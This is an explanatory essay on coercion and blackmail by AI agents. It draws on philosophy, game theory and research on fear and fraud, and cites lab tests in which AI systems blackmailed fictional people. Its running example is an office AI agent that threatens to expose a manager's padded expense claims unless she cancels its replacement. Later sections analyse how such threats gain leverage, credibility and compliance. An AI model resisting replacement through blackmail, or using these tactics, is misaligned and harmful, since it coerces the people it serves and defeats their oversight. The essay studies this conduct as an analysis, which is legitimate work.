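# Threats and coercion by AI agents: how they work and why people comply

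## What counts as coercion, and how does it differ from persuasion and manipulation?

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening or imposing harm or a penalty, so that they act to avoid it. Robbers coerce people, and so do states, which back their laws with penalties. Philosophers and lawyers developed the concept for humans, but it now also has to cover AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and can act through tools such as email, code or web accounts. In laboratory tests, some of these systems have blackmailed fictional people.

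An insurance firm runs an AI agent that sorts a department's mail, books its meetings and drafts its letters. The department's manager plans to replace it with a rival product at the end of the month, which would frustrate a goal the agent is pursuing. The agent writes to her, and in all three versions of this story she cancels the replacement. In the first, the agent tells her truthfully that the rival product costs more and cannot read the firm's older files. In the second, it tells her falsely that the legal department has forbidden the change. In the third, it has found padded expense claims in her mail, and it says it will keep quiet about them only if she cancels.

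The message about costs is persuasion, which changes what someone believes or wants by giving reasons, information or framings. The message about the legal department is deception, which changes what someone does by giving them a false belief. The message about the expenses contains a threat, which is a statement or signal that the speaker will make someone worse off unless they do as demanded. It becomes coercion because the manager gives in. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026), a study of AI agents that influence other AI agents, makes similar distinctions. A persuaded target comes to prefer the requested action, and a deceived one reasons from false premises. A coerced target may have no false beliefs or new desires, but the threat has made one of her options worse. These categories can overlap, as in a bluff, which is a threat that relies on a lie.

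Suppose instead that the agent reminds the manager every morning how many evenings it has saved her, and hints that only an ungrateful person would switch it off. This is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses, for example through guilt, fear or false urgency. Philosophers agree on examples more readily than on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and gaslighting among its everyday tactics, and sorts the theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each theory misses something. For example, people notice when they are being nagged, so manipulation cannot always be hidden influence.

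Joseph Raz wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The threat about the expenses removes the manager's option of replacing the agent and keeping her secret. The appeal to guilt leaves all her options in place and affects how she weighs them. The distinction is not always sharp, however. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that a refusal will upset him, and a patient who takes the drug, unconvinced, to keep his goodwill. They call this manipulation, but it clearly resembles a mild threat. Smith and colleagues have no separate category for such cases and count social pressure as a technique of persuasion, so what they measure as persuasion can include conduct that many philosophers would call manipulative.

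Social engineering is a computer security term for getting into systems or obtaining approvals by deceiving or pressuring people, without breaking the technology. The term describes a purpose, not a further mechanism of influence. If the agent could not stop the replacement itself, it could use social engineering by deceptively writing to a technician in the manager's name to have it stopped, or by trying to frighten the technician into stopping it.

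### Nozick's conditions

Most modern discussion of coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, and with the agent and the manager in the two roles, the agent coerces the manager if and only if:

1. the agent aims to keep her from going ahead with the replacement;
2. it communicates a claim to her;
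3. the claim indicates that, if she goes ahead, the agent will bring about some consequence that makes going ahead less desirable to her than not going ahead;
4. she finds the claim credible;
5. she does not go ahead;
6. part of her reason for not going ahead is to make that consequence less likely.

Much of this test concerns the manager's state of mind. If she cancels because the rival product has gone up in price, the agent has threatened but not coerced her. *Coercion*, Kiener's article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar case, in which a robbery victim thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. For Nozick, the target must also recognise the threat as a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on his essay, gives the example of a man who shouts that one more step means death, meaning that he will shoot. The hearer stops, but the man has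 not coerced him, because the hearer noticed a loose rock overhead and took the shout for friendly advice.

Condition 5 has the odd result that a failed attempt at coercion does not count as coercion. Most theorists accept this, but others see coercion as a technique and think a victim's resistance doesn't change what the coercer did. Grant Lamond reserves "coercion" for successful cases and speaks of the "coerciveness" of an attempt. This distinction is useful for AI because a fictional manager in a laboratory test cannot really give in, so the test records only the attempt.

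Nozick left direct force out of his account of coercion, but others include it. Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, which pushes or confines a person's body, from volitional coercion, which leaves the person to act but sets up the situation so that she must act in a certain way to avoid harm. If the agent revoked the manager's access to the purchasing system, that would be more like locking a door than making a threat.

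### Threats, offers and the baseline

Condition 3 raises a difficulty, because threats and offers can both take the form "I will do this if and only if you do that." A robber could say "Your money or your life," and so could a drug company selling a cure. Someone who makes a threat proposes to leave the target worse off than some baseline if she refuses, while someone who makes an offer does not. A customer who turns down a holiday package goes without a holiday, as she would have done anyway, but a passer-by who refuses to give a robber her purse gets hurt when she otherwise would not have been. A proposal that both rewards compliance and punishes refusal counts as a threat on this analysis, because refusal still leaves the target below the baseline.

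Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", where "expected" can mean either predicted or thought to be due. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip the next beating only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, since refusing brings only the usual beating, but a threat if the baseline is what morally ought to happen, since nobody should be beating the man at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the target prefers. Michael Gorr let the target's preferences decide in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an electricity company that cuts off customers who do not pay would then be coercing them, because they would prefer free electricity.

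Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book remains the starting point for work in this area, chose the moral baseline. To count as coercion under his test, a proposal must threaten to make the target worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights, and leave her no reasonable choice but to give in. The second requirement excludes trivial threats. It also depends on what is demanded. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but refusing might still be a reasonable choice if the demand were to commit a murder.

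The insurance manager is an awkward case for this view. On the predictive baseline, the agent has clearly threatened her, because the expense claims would have stayed hidden without its message. On the moral baseline, it may not have, because the firm is entitled to know about false claims, and a manager whose employer learns of them ends up no worse off than she ought to be. Kiener explains that some moralised theories address this problem by adding that a proposal is also illegitimate when it unduly ties a legitimate act to the demand, as when someone threatens to report a person's crimes unless he enrols in a clinical trial.

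Their opponents would drop the moral test. They argue that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing the gunman, however good the officer's reasons. But a purely predictive baseline can be too strict. A companion handout, also titled *Coercion* (2026), reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, yet has only made them a poorer offer. The baseline can also be too lenient. If the agent delayed the manager's mail for a month and then proposed to stop, delay would by then be normal, and the proposal would look like an offer. David Zimmerman instead asks how the target would fare if the proposer were not interfering. His example is an employer who offers a destitute islander a pittance while preventing anyone from building boats.

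According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer allowed different baselines for different questions, which seems sensible for AI agents too. The best baseline for judging whether an agent is pressuring someone is what would have happened without its interference, because an observer can estimate that before deciding what the firm, the manager and the software owe one another. Judging whether the manager has an excuse for giving in requires the moral baseline, because that is a moral question.

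### Warnings and punishments

If the agent correctly tells the manager that the rival company's staff will go through her expense files when they take over, it has given her a warning. According to Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening*, a warning reports a danger that exists independently of the report, whereas a threat creates a situation that would not otherwise exist. A true warning can put as much pressure on someone as a threat and still be a favour, but a false warning is a form of deception.

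Nozick tested the line between threats and warnings with an employer who announces that he will close the business if his workers vote for a union. He is threatening them if he would rather stay open but commits himself to closing in order to sway the vote, and warning them if he would close anyway and tells them only to inform them. The case is harder when he really would close but tells them so in order to sway the vote. An AI agent could easily end up in this position, for example if the firm has instructed it to report every false expense claim and it mentions this duty to the manager while arguing against its replacement in the same message.

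Punishment after the fact is different from coercion. If the replacement goes through and the agent, having demanded nothing, then sends the expense claims to the directors, it has harmed the manager but not coerced her, because she no longer had a decision to influence. In everyday English, "you'll pay for that" is also called a threat, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word for claims meant to motivate. A penalty announced in advance, as on a sign that trespassers will be prosecuted, does count as a threat, and punishing one person can make the threat to the next more believable.

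### The puzzle of blackmail

The agent's message about the expenses is extortion, which means demanding money or another benefit under threat of harm. More specifically, it is blackmail, which is extortion that threatens to release damaging information. (Legal usage varies. In England and Wales, the offence of blackmail covers unwarranted demands "with menaces" generally, while American law mostly ties the word to information.) The agent is trying to stay in operation rather than get money, but blackmail doesn't require a demand for money.

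Blackmail has puzzled legal theorists for decades. Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, illustrates the problem with two cases. In the first, an acquaintance discovers that a husband is unfaithful and tells the wife. This is lawful, and many people would think it morally permissible. In the second, he threatens to tell the wife unless the husband pays him $10,000. That is a crime, although he may lawfully tell the wife, keep quiet, or ask anyone for money. Berman observes that a threat is ordinarily as permissible as the act it threatens. Blackmail is an exception because the threat is wrong even when the act is permissible. Nuclear deterrence may be an exception of the opposite kind, if a state may threaten an attack that it would be wrong to carry out.

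Hard bargaining is not illegal in itself. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog at Reason, a sole proprietor may demand $10,000 to keep doing business with someone, and a homeowner may demand the same sum from a neighbour in exchange for not selling to a person the neighbour dislikes. *The Second Paradox of Blackmail* (2015) notes that lawyers commonly treat a payment for silence as lawful if the person whose secret it is proposes it, even though demanding the same payment would be blackmail.

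Several of the proposed solutions focus on the effects of permitting blackmail. Economists argue that it is inefficient, Richard Epstein argues that it encourages force or fraud, and Jeffrie Murphy argues that it encourages invasions of privacy. Berman objects that the economic argument does not justify punishing "adventitious" blackmail, in which the blackmailer merely happened on the secret. The office agent found the secret this way, while sorting the mail as the firm had asked. Berman's own theory treats blackmail as a form of coercion, a wrong that can invalidate the victim's consent to the bargain. This theory fits the agent's case better because the wrong lies in the pressure on the manager, not in how anyone learned the secret.

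### Why an agent has leverage that a chatbot lacks

Anderson remarks that threatening is a curious thing to do because it gives the target notice. Someone who hears a threat to pick his pocket will mostly just hold on to his wallet. For a threat to have force, the speaker needs leverage, meaning something that gives them the power to hurt the target, such as a secret, access or control of a resource. Without leverage, the words only sound like a threat, and a listener may well take them for a joke or bravado.

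A chatbot that only answers messages in a window is mostly in that position. People confide in it, so it may hold a lot of information, but it can only show text to the person who supplied that information, and she can close the window. The office agent reads what the manager wrote to other people and what they wrote about her, none of which she chose to tell it. It can also write to the directors without her help. A firm that wants software to read and answer its mail has to grant both permissions, so an agent given that job also gets the leverage. The agent may lose that leverage, though, if the manager can cut off its access before it sends anything.

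To study coercion, Smith and colleagues gave one AI agent tools that it could repurpose to put pressure on another, and kept the rest of the environment the same. Some tools imposed operational consequences on the other agent, and others raised the risk of financial or reputational harm to a named human. System alerts showed the target these consequences so that a threat could be credible. The target was also an AI agent, which may experience nothing, but the researchers argue that a threat can still make it worse off in functional terms by affecting its tasks, the tools it depends on and its performance measures.

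### Threatening without settled intentions

We can treat the threatening agent in the same functional way. Nozick's first condition requires an aim, and philosophers dispute whether language models have intentions in the sense that people do. But this dispute has limited bearing on whether someone faces a threat. Anderson points out that people face a threat even when the speaker is bluffing or has not decided whether to carry it out. On Anderson's account, the speaker uses a power over the target to narrow what she can do. An email from the office agent can narrow the manager's choices in this way whether or not the agent has intentions.

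The remaining condition is that the agent aims to influence her, and a thin notion of aim is enough here. In this sense, the agent aims to get its replacement cancelled if what it writes depends on what would get it cancelled. Researchers can test for that dependence by rerunning the scenario without the planned replacement, or without the goal that the replacement would frustrate, and seeing whether the threats disappear. If the threats continue, the agent may only be producing the sort of text that such a situation suggests, and it is doubtful that it meets Nozick's first condition even in the thin sense. The manager can't run that test, and has only an email with an accurate account of her expense claims, from a sender with access to the directors' addresses.

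## What makes a threat work?

The manager at the insurance firm now has to answer the agent's email about her expense claims. If she goes ahead with the replacement, the agent may send the claims to the directors. If she cancels it, the agent may send them anyway, or come back next year with another demand. Four quantities describe her position:

- *c* is what it costs her to comply;
- *H* is the harm she would suffer if the claims came out;
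- *p* is the chance, in her estimate, that this harm follows if she refuses;
- *q* is the chance that it follows even though she complied.

Refusing has an expected cost of *pH*. Complying costs her *c* for certain and leaves a risk worth *qH*. If she only weighs costs, she complies when *c* + *qH* is less than *pH*, which rearranges to:

(*p* − *q*)*H* > *c*

Suppose that cancelling the replacement would cost her a $10,000 bonus, that disclosure would cost her $100,000 in lost pay, and that she sees a 30% chance of disclosure if she refuses. If she thinks complying would lower that chance to 15%, complying has an expected cost of $25,000 and refusing one of $30,000, so she complies. If she thinks complying would lower it only to 22%, complying has an expected cost of $32,000, so she refuses. At 20%, the expected costs are equal. The harm and the demand are the same in both cases, and she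 finds the threat equally believable. She refuses in the second case because complying doesn't reduce the risk of disclosure enough to justify losing the bonus.

A threat therefore depends on two beliefs. Credibility is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry out the threat if she refuses, and assurance is her confidence that the harm will not follow if she complies. In this calculation, raising either by one percentage point has the same effect. A bigger threatened harm can make up for a small gap between *p* and *q*. With *q* at 22%, the harm would have to exceed $125,000 for her to give in. If she expected disclosure to be equally likely whether or not she complied, no harm would be large enough.

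The economist Thomas Schelling described coercion as a kind of bargain in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats. Coercion can work only when complying would hurt the target less than the threatener could. The inequality also limits how much the threatener can demand. With *q* at 15%, the manager would give up at most $15,000 to keep her secret, so an agent that demanded more would get nothing.

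*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that act for a threatened user. The models have instructions to ignore bluffs, impossible threats and trivial ones, and to yield to highly effective ones. Some people instead refuse every threat as a policy, regardless of the sum in a particular case. A legal ban on payment can also change the sum by raising *c*.

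### The trouble with assurance

Most research on coercion has focused on credibility. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that this leaves out half the problem. American threats against other states have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the method of counting, and stronger states in general have got what they demanded only 36% of the time. These figures probably understate how well threats work, because a state that would give in easily may do so before anyone threatens it openly. Still, such low rates are hard to explain if only power and resolve matter.

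Pauly's explanation is an "assurance dilemma", in which what a coercer does to make its threat more believable also makes its promise of restraint less believable. Suppose the agent shows that it is serious by telling the manager that copies of her claims are now stored in several places outside the firm. She raises her estimate of *p* from 30% to 45%. But more copies also mean more ways for the claims to leak after she has given in, so she raises *q* from 15% to 36%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 9. Complying now saves her an expected $9,000, which is less than the bonus, so the threat fails even though it is more credible.

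Pauly gives three reasons why targets expect punishment even if they comply. The coercer may have other demands, other coercers may punish them anyway, and the concession may reveal something that invites further threats. All three apply to blackmail. An auditor could find the manager's claims whatever the agent does, and the manager would confirm that she has something to hide by cancelling the replacement.

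Libya's decision to give up its nuclear programme in 2003 is one of Pauly's main cases. The invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam Hussein made American threats about as credible as threats can be, yet each led Muammar Qaddafi to ask for assurances rather than simply give in. The American and British governments showed him intelligence they already held, so that he would know a confession would tell them little new. He took the deal, and eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow him. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* similarly concludes that greater power makes threats more credible and assurances less so, and that powerful states therefore need a reputation for restraint. A survey experiment in which Americans considered a hypothetical dispute with China supports this conclusion.

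An honest threatener may want to give an assurance but have no way to do so. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. One desperate solution is for the prisoner to commit some disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, so that each can expose the other. A blackmailer has the reverse problem, because the promise he cannot make binding is his own. He cannot return a secret the way he could return a stolen painting, and the victim cannot check that he has deleted the last copy.

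### When threats pay

The threatener has a sum to do as well. Let *k* be the cost of making one threat, *R* the gain from one that succeeds, and *s* the share of targets who comply. On average each threat brings in *sR* and costs *k*, so threats pay when:

*s* > *k*/*R*

If a successful threat brings in $1,000 and each threat costs $50 to research and write, the threatener breaks even when 5% of targets comply. If the cost falls to $1, only one target in 1,000 needs to comply. The threatener can then profit even if almost everyone ignores the messages, so a low success rate doesn't mean the threats will stop.

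This calculation leaves out what happens after a target refuses. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* point out that a threat costs its maker something when it fails to influence the target. If the threatener spends an average of *e* on punishing each target who refuses, the break-even share rises to (*k* + *e*)/(*R* + *e*). With a $1 message and $20 of punishment, the share is about 2.1%, roughly twenty times that of a threatener who never follows through. Threateners who can send messages cheaply therefore have a strong reason to bluff, which gives targets a strong reason to suspect a bluff.

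### Why believe a threat?

People who make threats often don't want to carry them out. They threaten so that they won't have to act, and once the threat has failed, acting only leaves them worse off. Schelling illustrates this problem in *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the 1966 book, with a scene from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*. A pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where the money is. The captive keeps quiet, the mate laughs because everyone present knows a dead man can't tell them anything, and the captain puts the knife away.

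The office agent has this problem too. After the firm has replaced it, sending the expense claims to the directors will not bring it back. If it sends them earlier, it loses its leverage, because the manager has no reason to give in once the secret is out. But sending them takes only one email, whereas a state that carries out a nuclear threat may destroy itself. The agent's threatened act would hurt its target much more than it would hurt the agent, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists this imbalance as one condition that favours extortion. The imbalance helps because people more readily believe a threat when carrying it out would do the threatener little harm, but it isn't essential. Schelling remarks that a driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and will succeed if the other driver believes him.

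Schelling's best-known answer is commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to take an action even if it is no longer in one's interest. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this must plan for a fight. A driver going too fast to stop leaves the other driver with what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid a crash. People can also commit themselves through contracts, or by handing the decision to a representative who gets paid only for carrying out the threat. In each case the threatener gains by giving up a choice. But the target has to know about the commitment, and any loophole she can see weakens its effect. Commitment is also dangerous, because if both sides bind themselves before either learns of the other's move, they get the outcome that neither wanted.

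Ellsberg's lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given in 1959, listed other methods besides binding oneself irrevocably. A threatener can stake something he will lose if he backs down, make the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational. Ellsberg added that Hitler did not have to pretend to be irrational. Schelling's example of the last method comes from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist walks freely past the London police because he carries a bomb in his coat and they believe he would set it off.

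Reputation can make a threat believable because the threatener loses it by not following through. A threatener who expects more disputes may carry out a threat even at some harm to himself, so that people believe the next one. Schelling thought this was the main reason for American commitments in places of little value in themselves, since giving way in one would have made threats about the others hard to believe. Dividing a large threat into a series of small ones also helps. A donor government that threatens to end all aid may not seem serious, but it can cut a little after each misuse of funds, and the first few cuts make the rest believable. Both methods require continuity between the present dispute and later ones, and a threatener who stakes his reputation on every minor dispute soon devalues it.

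Some harms are so large that no commitment to inflict them seems believable. For these, Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener does something, such as fighting a limited war, that raises the risk of nuclear war through accident, panic or misunderstanding, rather than threatening to start one deliberately. He leaves it to the other side to reduce the risk by withdrawing. In terms of the inequality, a very large *H* makes up for a very small *p*. A 0.2% added risk of losing $10 million has an expected cost of $20,000, enough to justify paying $10,000 if paying removes the risk. The threatener shares the danger, and since he does not fully control the outcome, his reluctance to cause it does less to weaken the threat. Later work by McDermott attributes part of the chance to differences in leaders' tolerance for risk, emotional self-control and resilience,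 which leave neither side sure how the other will react.

### Deterring and compelling

A threat can be meant to stop someone from doing something, which is deterrence, or to make them do something, which Schelling named "compellence". He thought compellence was usually harder.

Deterrence and compellence differ first in who has to move. A driver who parks across a road can wait, and anyone who wants to get through must decide whether to hit him. A driver who wants the parked car to move has to drive at it, fast enough that he can't stop but early enough for the other driver to get out of the way. Compellence also needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that she doesn't have to. A demand to "go back" is also less clear than one to "stop where you are," because it doesn't specify how far.

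Assurance is also harder when a threat demands action. The target of a deterrent threat sees each day that she is left alone as long as she stays put. A target who has been told to retreat a mile has only the threatener's word that he won't demand a second one. Schelling notes in passing that ordinary blackmailers have this trouble. Finally, compliance is more humiliating when everyone can see it. The Soviet government could hardly pretend that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway, whereas nobody can prove that American threats kept it out of Western Europe. A target who would lose face by complying has a larger *c*, and pressure can raise it further.

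The line between deterrence and compellence is not sharp, and Schelling placed demands to stop something already under way closer to compellence. The manager must reverse a replacement she has already begun, but in other respects the agent's demand resembles deterrence. The deadline is the end of the month, cancelling is clearly defined, and she can tell her colleagues that the rival product was too expensive. An agent that wants only to keep running therefore has an easier demand to make than one that wants money or continuing help. Each month without a new demand would also reassure her, although the agent would still have her secret when it next wanted something.

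### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent's clearest advantages are its knowledge of the target and how easily it can make each threat, while its clearest weakness is reputation. Its ability to commit itself to carrying out a threat and its exposure to punishment could each help or hurt it, depending on how much control people keep over it.

**Knowledge of the target** mostly strengthens an agent's threats. Schelling observed that exploiting a power to hurt requires knowing what the other side treasures and what scares it. An agent that reads a department's mail can learn which disclosure each person would dread and roughly how much each could afford to pay. A blackmailer who asks everyone for $10,000 gets nothing from a victim whose limit is $4,000, and too little from one who would pay $15,000. An agent that can estimate these limits can set each demand just below them. But a victim who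 realises how much the agent knows will also realise how many further demands it could make, which raises *q*.

**The cost per threat** (*k*) matters more to the threatener's profits than to any one victim. When software does the research and the writing, *k* falls, and threats become worthwhile against people who were not worth a human blackmailer's time. A cheaply produced message is no more frightening, and may be less so, because effort is one sign that a threatener is serious. A person who suspects that thousands of others received the same threat may doubt that the sender will follow up on hers. But *k*/*R* can fall a very long way, and the compliance rate would have to fall just as far to cancel the gain.

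**The ability to make binding commitments** could greatly strengthen an agent's threats, though today's agents have it only in part. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that developers may give agents this ability to help them cooperate, and that it would also make their threats credible. It could even support threats with complicated demands, which Schelling thought were hard to make clear. Such a commitment is credible only to the extent that no human can step in, which gives people who want to threaten others a reason to hand control to a machine. Governments have tried something similar with soldiers. Schelling cites a Swiss order of 1940 that told every soldier to treat any instruction not to resist an invasion as enemy propaganda.

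The manager, however, has no evidence of any such commitment. A language model that writes that it will certainly act is not bound to do so, and its operator may change its instructions tomorrow. If the model behaves unpredictably, it may pose a threat that leaves something to chance even though nobody planned one, but it is also less likely to keep its side of the bargain. In some cases, a binding commitment could help assure the victim that the attacker will keep its side. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's data, which would work better if the attacker could commit to restoring the data on payment. The victim can check whether her data has been restored, but neither she nor the office manager can check that every copy of a secret has been deleted.

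**Reputation** is a weakness for most agents. An agent that acts through a new account and may not exist next month has no record of carrying out threats or keeping promises, and little future business to protect. It can build a record by dealing repeatedly with the same person, and copies of a widely used model might share a reputation, since people who learn what one copy did will expect the same from the others. But if a model became known for punishing people who refused it, its owners would have an urgent reason to withdraw it.

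**Exposure to punishment** differs between AI agents and humans. A person who sends threats risks prison, and this risk belongs in *k*. If each $1 message also carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a penalty worth $40,000, the break-even share would rise from 0.1% to 4.1%. Courts cannot imprison software, so the penalty deters only if it falls on the people who run the agent, or if the agent's aims give it something to lose. An agent that expects to be shut down anyway may have very little to lose, which makes its threats more credible because it lacks the usual reason not to carry them out.

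But people can also stop an agent before it acts, which they can rarely do with a human blackmailer. If the manager expects a technician to cut off the agent's access before it writes to the directors, her estimate of *p* drops sharply. However, she would have to ask the technician to do this and give a reason that did not involve her expenses.

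## Why do people give in to threats?

Few people work out *pH* and *qH* before answering a threat. The insurance manager is alone when she reads the agent's email, which is about something she is ashamed of, and a deadline is approaching. Each of these facts can change her answer even if what she stands to lose stays the same. Most make her more likely to give in, but people also refuse threats they would be better off obeying. Researchers can't really blackmail volunteers, so much of the evidence comes from related subjects such as health campaigns, email fraud and obedience experiments.

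### Fear

The largest body of research on frightening messages concerns fear appeals, which describe the harm people face if they ignore advice, as anti-smoking advertisements do. A fear appeal is a warning rather than a threat by the speaker, so a woman whose clinic urges her to get screened for breast cancer doesn't have to wonder whether the clinic is bluffing or will keep its word. The research therefore helps explain how fear affects decisions, but not how people respond to someone who has deliberately put them in danger.

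The best-known theory is the Extended Parallel Process Model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change* (Ferrara, Roberto and Witte, 2012) illustrates it with a musical performance that encouraged women in rural Bangladesh to attend free breast cancer screening. A woman in the audience first judges how likely she is to get the disease and how serious it would be. If either seems low, she ignores the message. If both seem high, she becomes afraid and considers whether screening works and whether she could manage to go. If she answers yes to both questions, she controls the danger by getting screened. If she answers no to either, she tries to control her fear instead, which leaves the danger unchanged. She may avoid the subject, deny the risk or dismiss the message as manipulation.

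These judgements correspond roughly to the quantities in the manager's calculation. The likelihood and seriousness of the disease are like *p* and *H*. The belief that screening works (response efficacy) is like the gap between *p* and *q*, which is how far the recommended act reduces the chance of harm. The belief that one can get screened (self-efficacy) depends partly on *c*. But if acting seemed useless, someone who only made this calculation would calmly decline to act, whereas Witte's frightened person may stop thinking about the danger at all.

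*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 participants, to compare people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, which is a modest effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the frightening message would score higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages did nothing.

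The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement that the advice works or that the audience could follow it, and 0.21 when it did not. This supports only part of Witte's theory. These statements helped, but messages without them still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Witte and Mike Allen had reported a similar result in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). They found that threat and efficacy mostly worked independently and that their effects added together, though defensive reactions were greatest when strong fear appeals were paired with weak efficacy messages.

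Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of reassurance separately across 158 comparisons and 19,736 participants. Fear appeals influenced intentions and behaviour more when they included information that the recommended act works. Telling the audience that they were capable of the act made no detectable difference. If this carries over to threats, it supports Pauly's view that assurance matters.

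Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that highly frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison and the margin of error was wide. In the manager's calculation, by contrast, a larger *H* always makes compliance more attractive as long as complying reduces the risk. They also found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended a single act, such as a vaccination, as when they recommended a lasting habit. Someone making a threat may likewise find it easier to get one payment than continuing obedience.

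All these averages mix what people thought or intended with what they did, and the evidence on behaviour is weaker. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found favourable effects on many attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and its fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

A blackmail victim may also respond to fear in more than one way. Fear may lead the manager to cancel the replacement, or to call a technician if she believes he could cut off the agent in time. If she sees no way out, she may leave the email unanswered and try not to think about it, which looks the same to the agent as a refusal.

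### Narrowed attention and time pressure

Fear also affects what people notice. *Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud*, a review of research on phone and online fraud, reports that strong emotional arousal narrows people's attention and makes their decisions more impulsive. In a related effect that psychologists call weapon focus, witnesses to armed crimes tend to remember the gun better than the gunman's face. A frightened manager may picture the directors reading her expense claims and give little thought to whether the agent would send them anyway, in effect considering *H* but neglecting *p* and *q*.

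A deadline has a similar effect because checking takes time. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 university students and staff to judge whether 36 emails, half of them genuine, were real or phishing (fraudulent messages that try to get people to click a link or hand over details). Some participants had five minutes for the whole set, while the others had no limit and took about 10 to 15. On a scale where zero means guessing, the hurried group scored 1.00 at telling the two kinds apart and the unhurried group scored 1.19. The time limit accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores. People without a limit also made many mistakes, and average accuracy across everyone was 68%.

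Time pressure may make people more vulnerable to fraud when a message warns of a loss than when it offers a gain. In *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025) showed 170 people in China honest and fraudulent messages. Some offered the recipient a gain, and others warned of a loss that the recipient could still avoid. A time limit made people worse at spotting the fraudulent loss messages but did not significantly affect how well they spotted the fraudulent offers. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people quickly recognise an offer that looks too good to be true, whereas a message about a frozen account has no such obvious clue and takes longer to identify as fraud. The study used only four fraudulent messages of each type, so quirks of wording could explain some of the difference.

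Both experiments tested whether people could spot a lie. The manager's problem is different, because the claims are real and the agent has them. With a deadline, she loses the time to find out whether she has other options, for instance by asking a lawyer what would really happen if the directors knew. This effect could be larger or smaller than the one in the email experiments.

### Aversion to loss

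The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in their 1979 paper on prospect theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position, and give more weight to losses. A common estimate is that a loss feels about twice as bad as an equal gain feels good.

This can turn a refusal into compliance. Suppose again that the manager thinks complying would cut the chance of disclosure from 30% to 22%. Complying would then save her an expected $8,000 but cost her a $10,000 bonus, so she would refuse. But she may see the bonus as a gain she has not yet received, and the $100,000 in pay she would lose from disclosure as something she already has. If forgone gains count for half as much as losses, giving up the bonus feels like losing $5,000, which is less than the $8,000 she expects to save, so she complies. The threat works better because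 the agent has asked her to forgo a gain instead of giving up something she already has.

Prospect theory often predicts that people will refuse a threat when compliance itself feels like a loss. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's hypothetical problems, 92% of respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses more on average. A victim who has to pay up front faces a similar choice between a certain loss and a possible larger one, and may refuse even when paying would lose her less on average.

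When the chance of harm is tiny, people tend to do the opposite and accept the certain loss. Given a choice between a certain loss of 5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, which are equal on average, 83% chose the certain loss. This preference leads people to buy insurance, and it should also lead some of them to pay off threats they think are almost certainly empty. Loss aversion is therefore a poor general explanation of why people give in. It is most useful for explaining why a bluff about something terrible can bring in small payments.

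### Shame and isolation

Disclosure does more harm to the victim when the secret is shameful, and shame also discourages the victim from telling anyone who might help. For example, a manager being blackmailed by an AI agent may avoid asking a technician to cut it off because she would have to explain why.

The best evidence comes from sextortion, which means threatening to share nude or sexual images of someone unless they comply with a demand. Ray and Henry (2024), in *Sextortion*, reviewed 24 studies and found that few victims reported what had happened or sought help, because of shame, fear and a low opinion of the police and online platforms. Only 16% of respondents to a University of New Hampshire survey had gone to the police, and one in five had contacted the website or app, according to PR Newswire's *Researchers Find 'Sextortion' Leaves Painful Aftermath, With Limited Help Options*.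 Thorn, an American organisation that works against the sexual exploitation of children, reports in *The state of sextortion in 2025* that 16% of young victims never told anyone.

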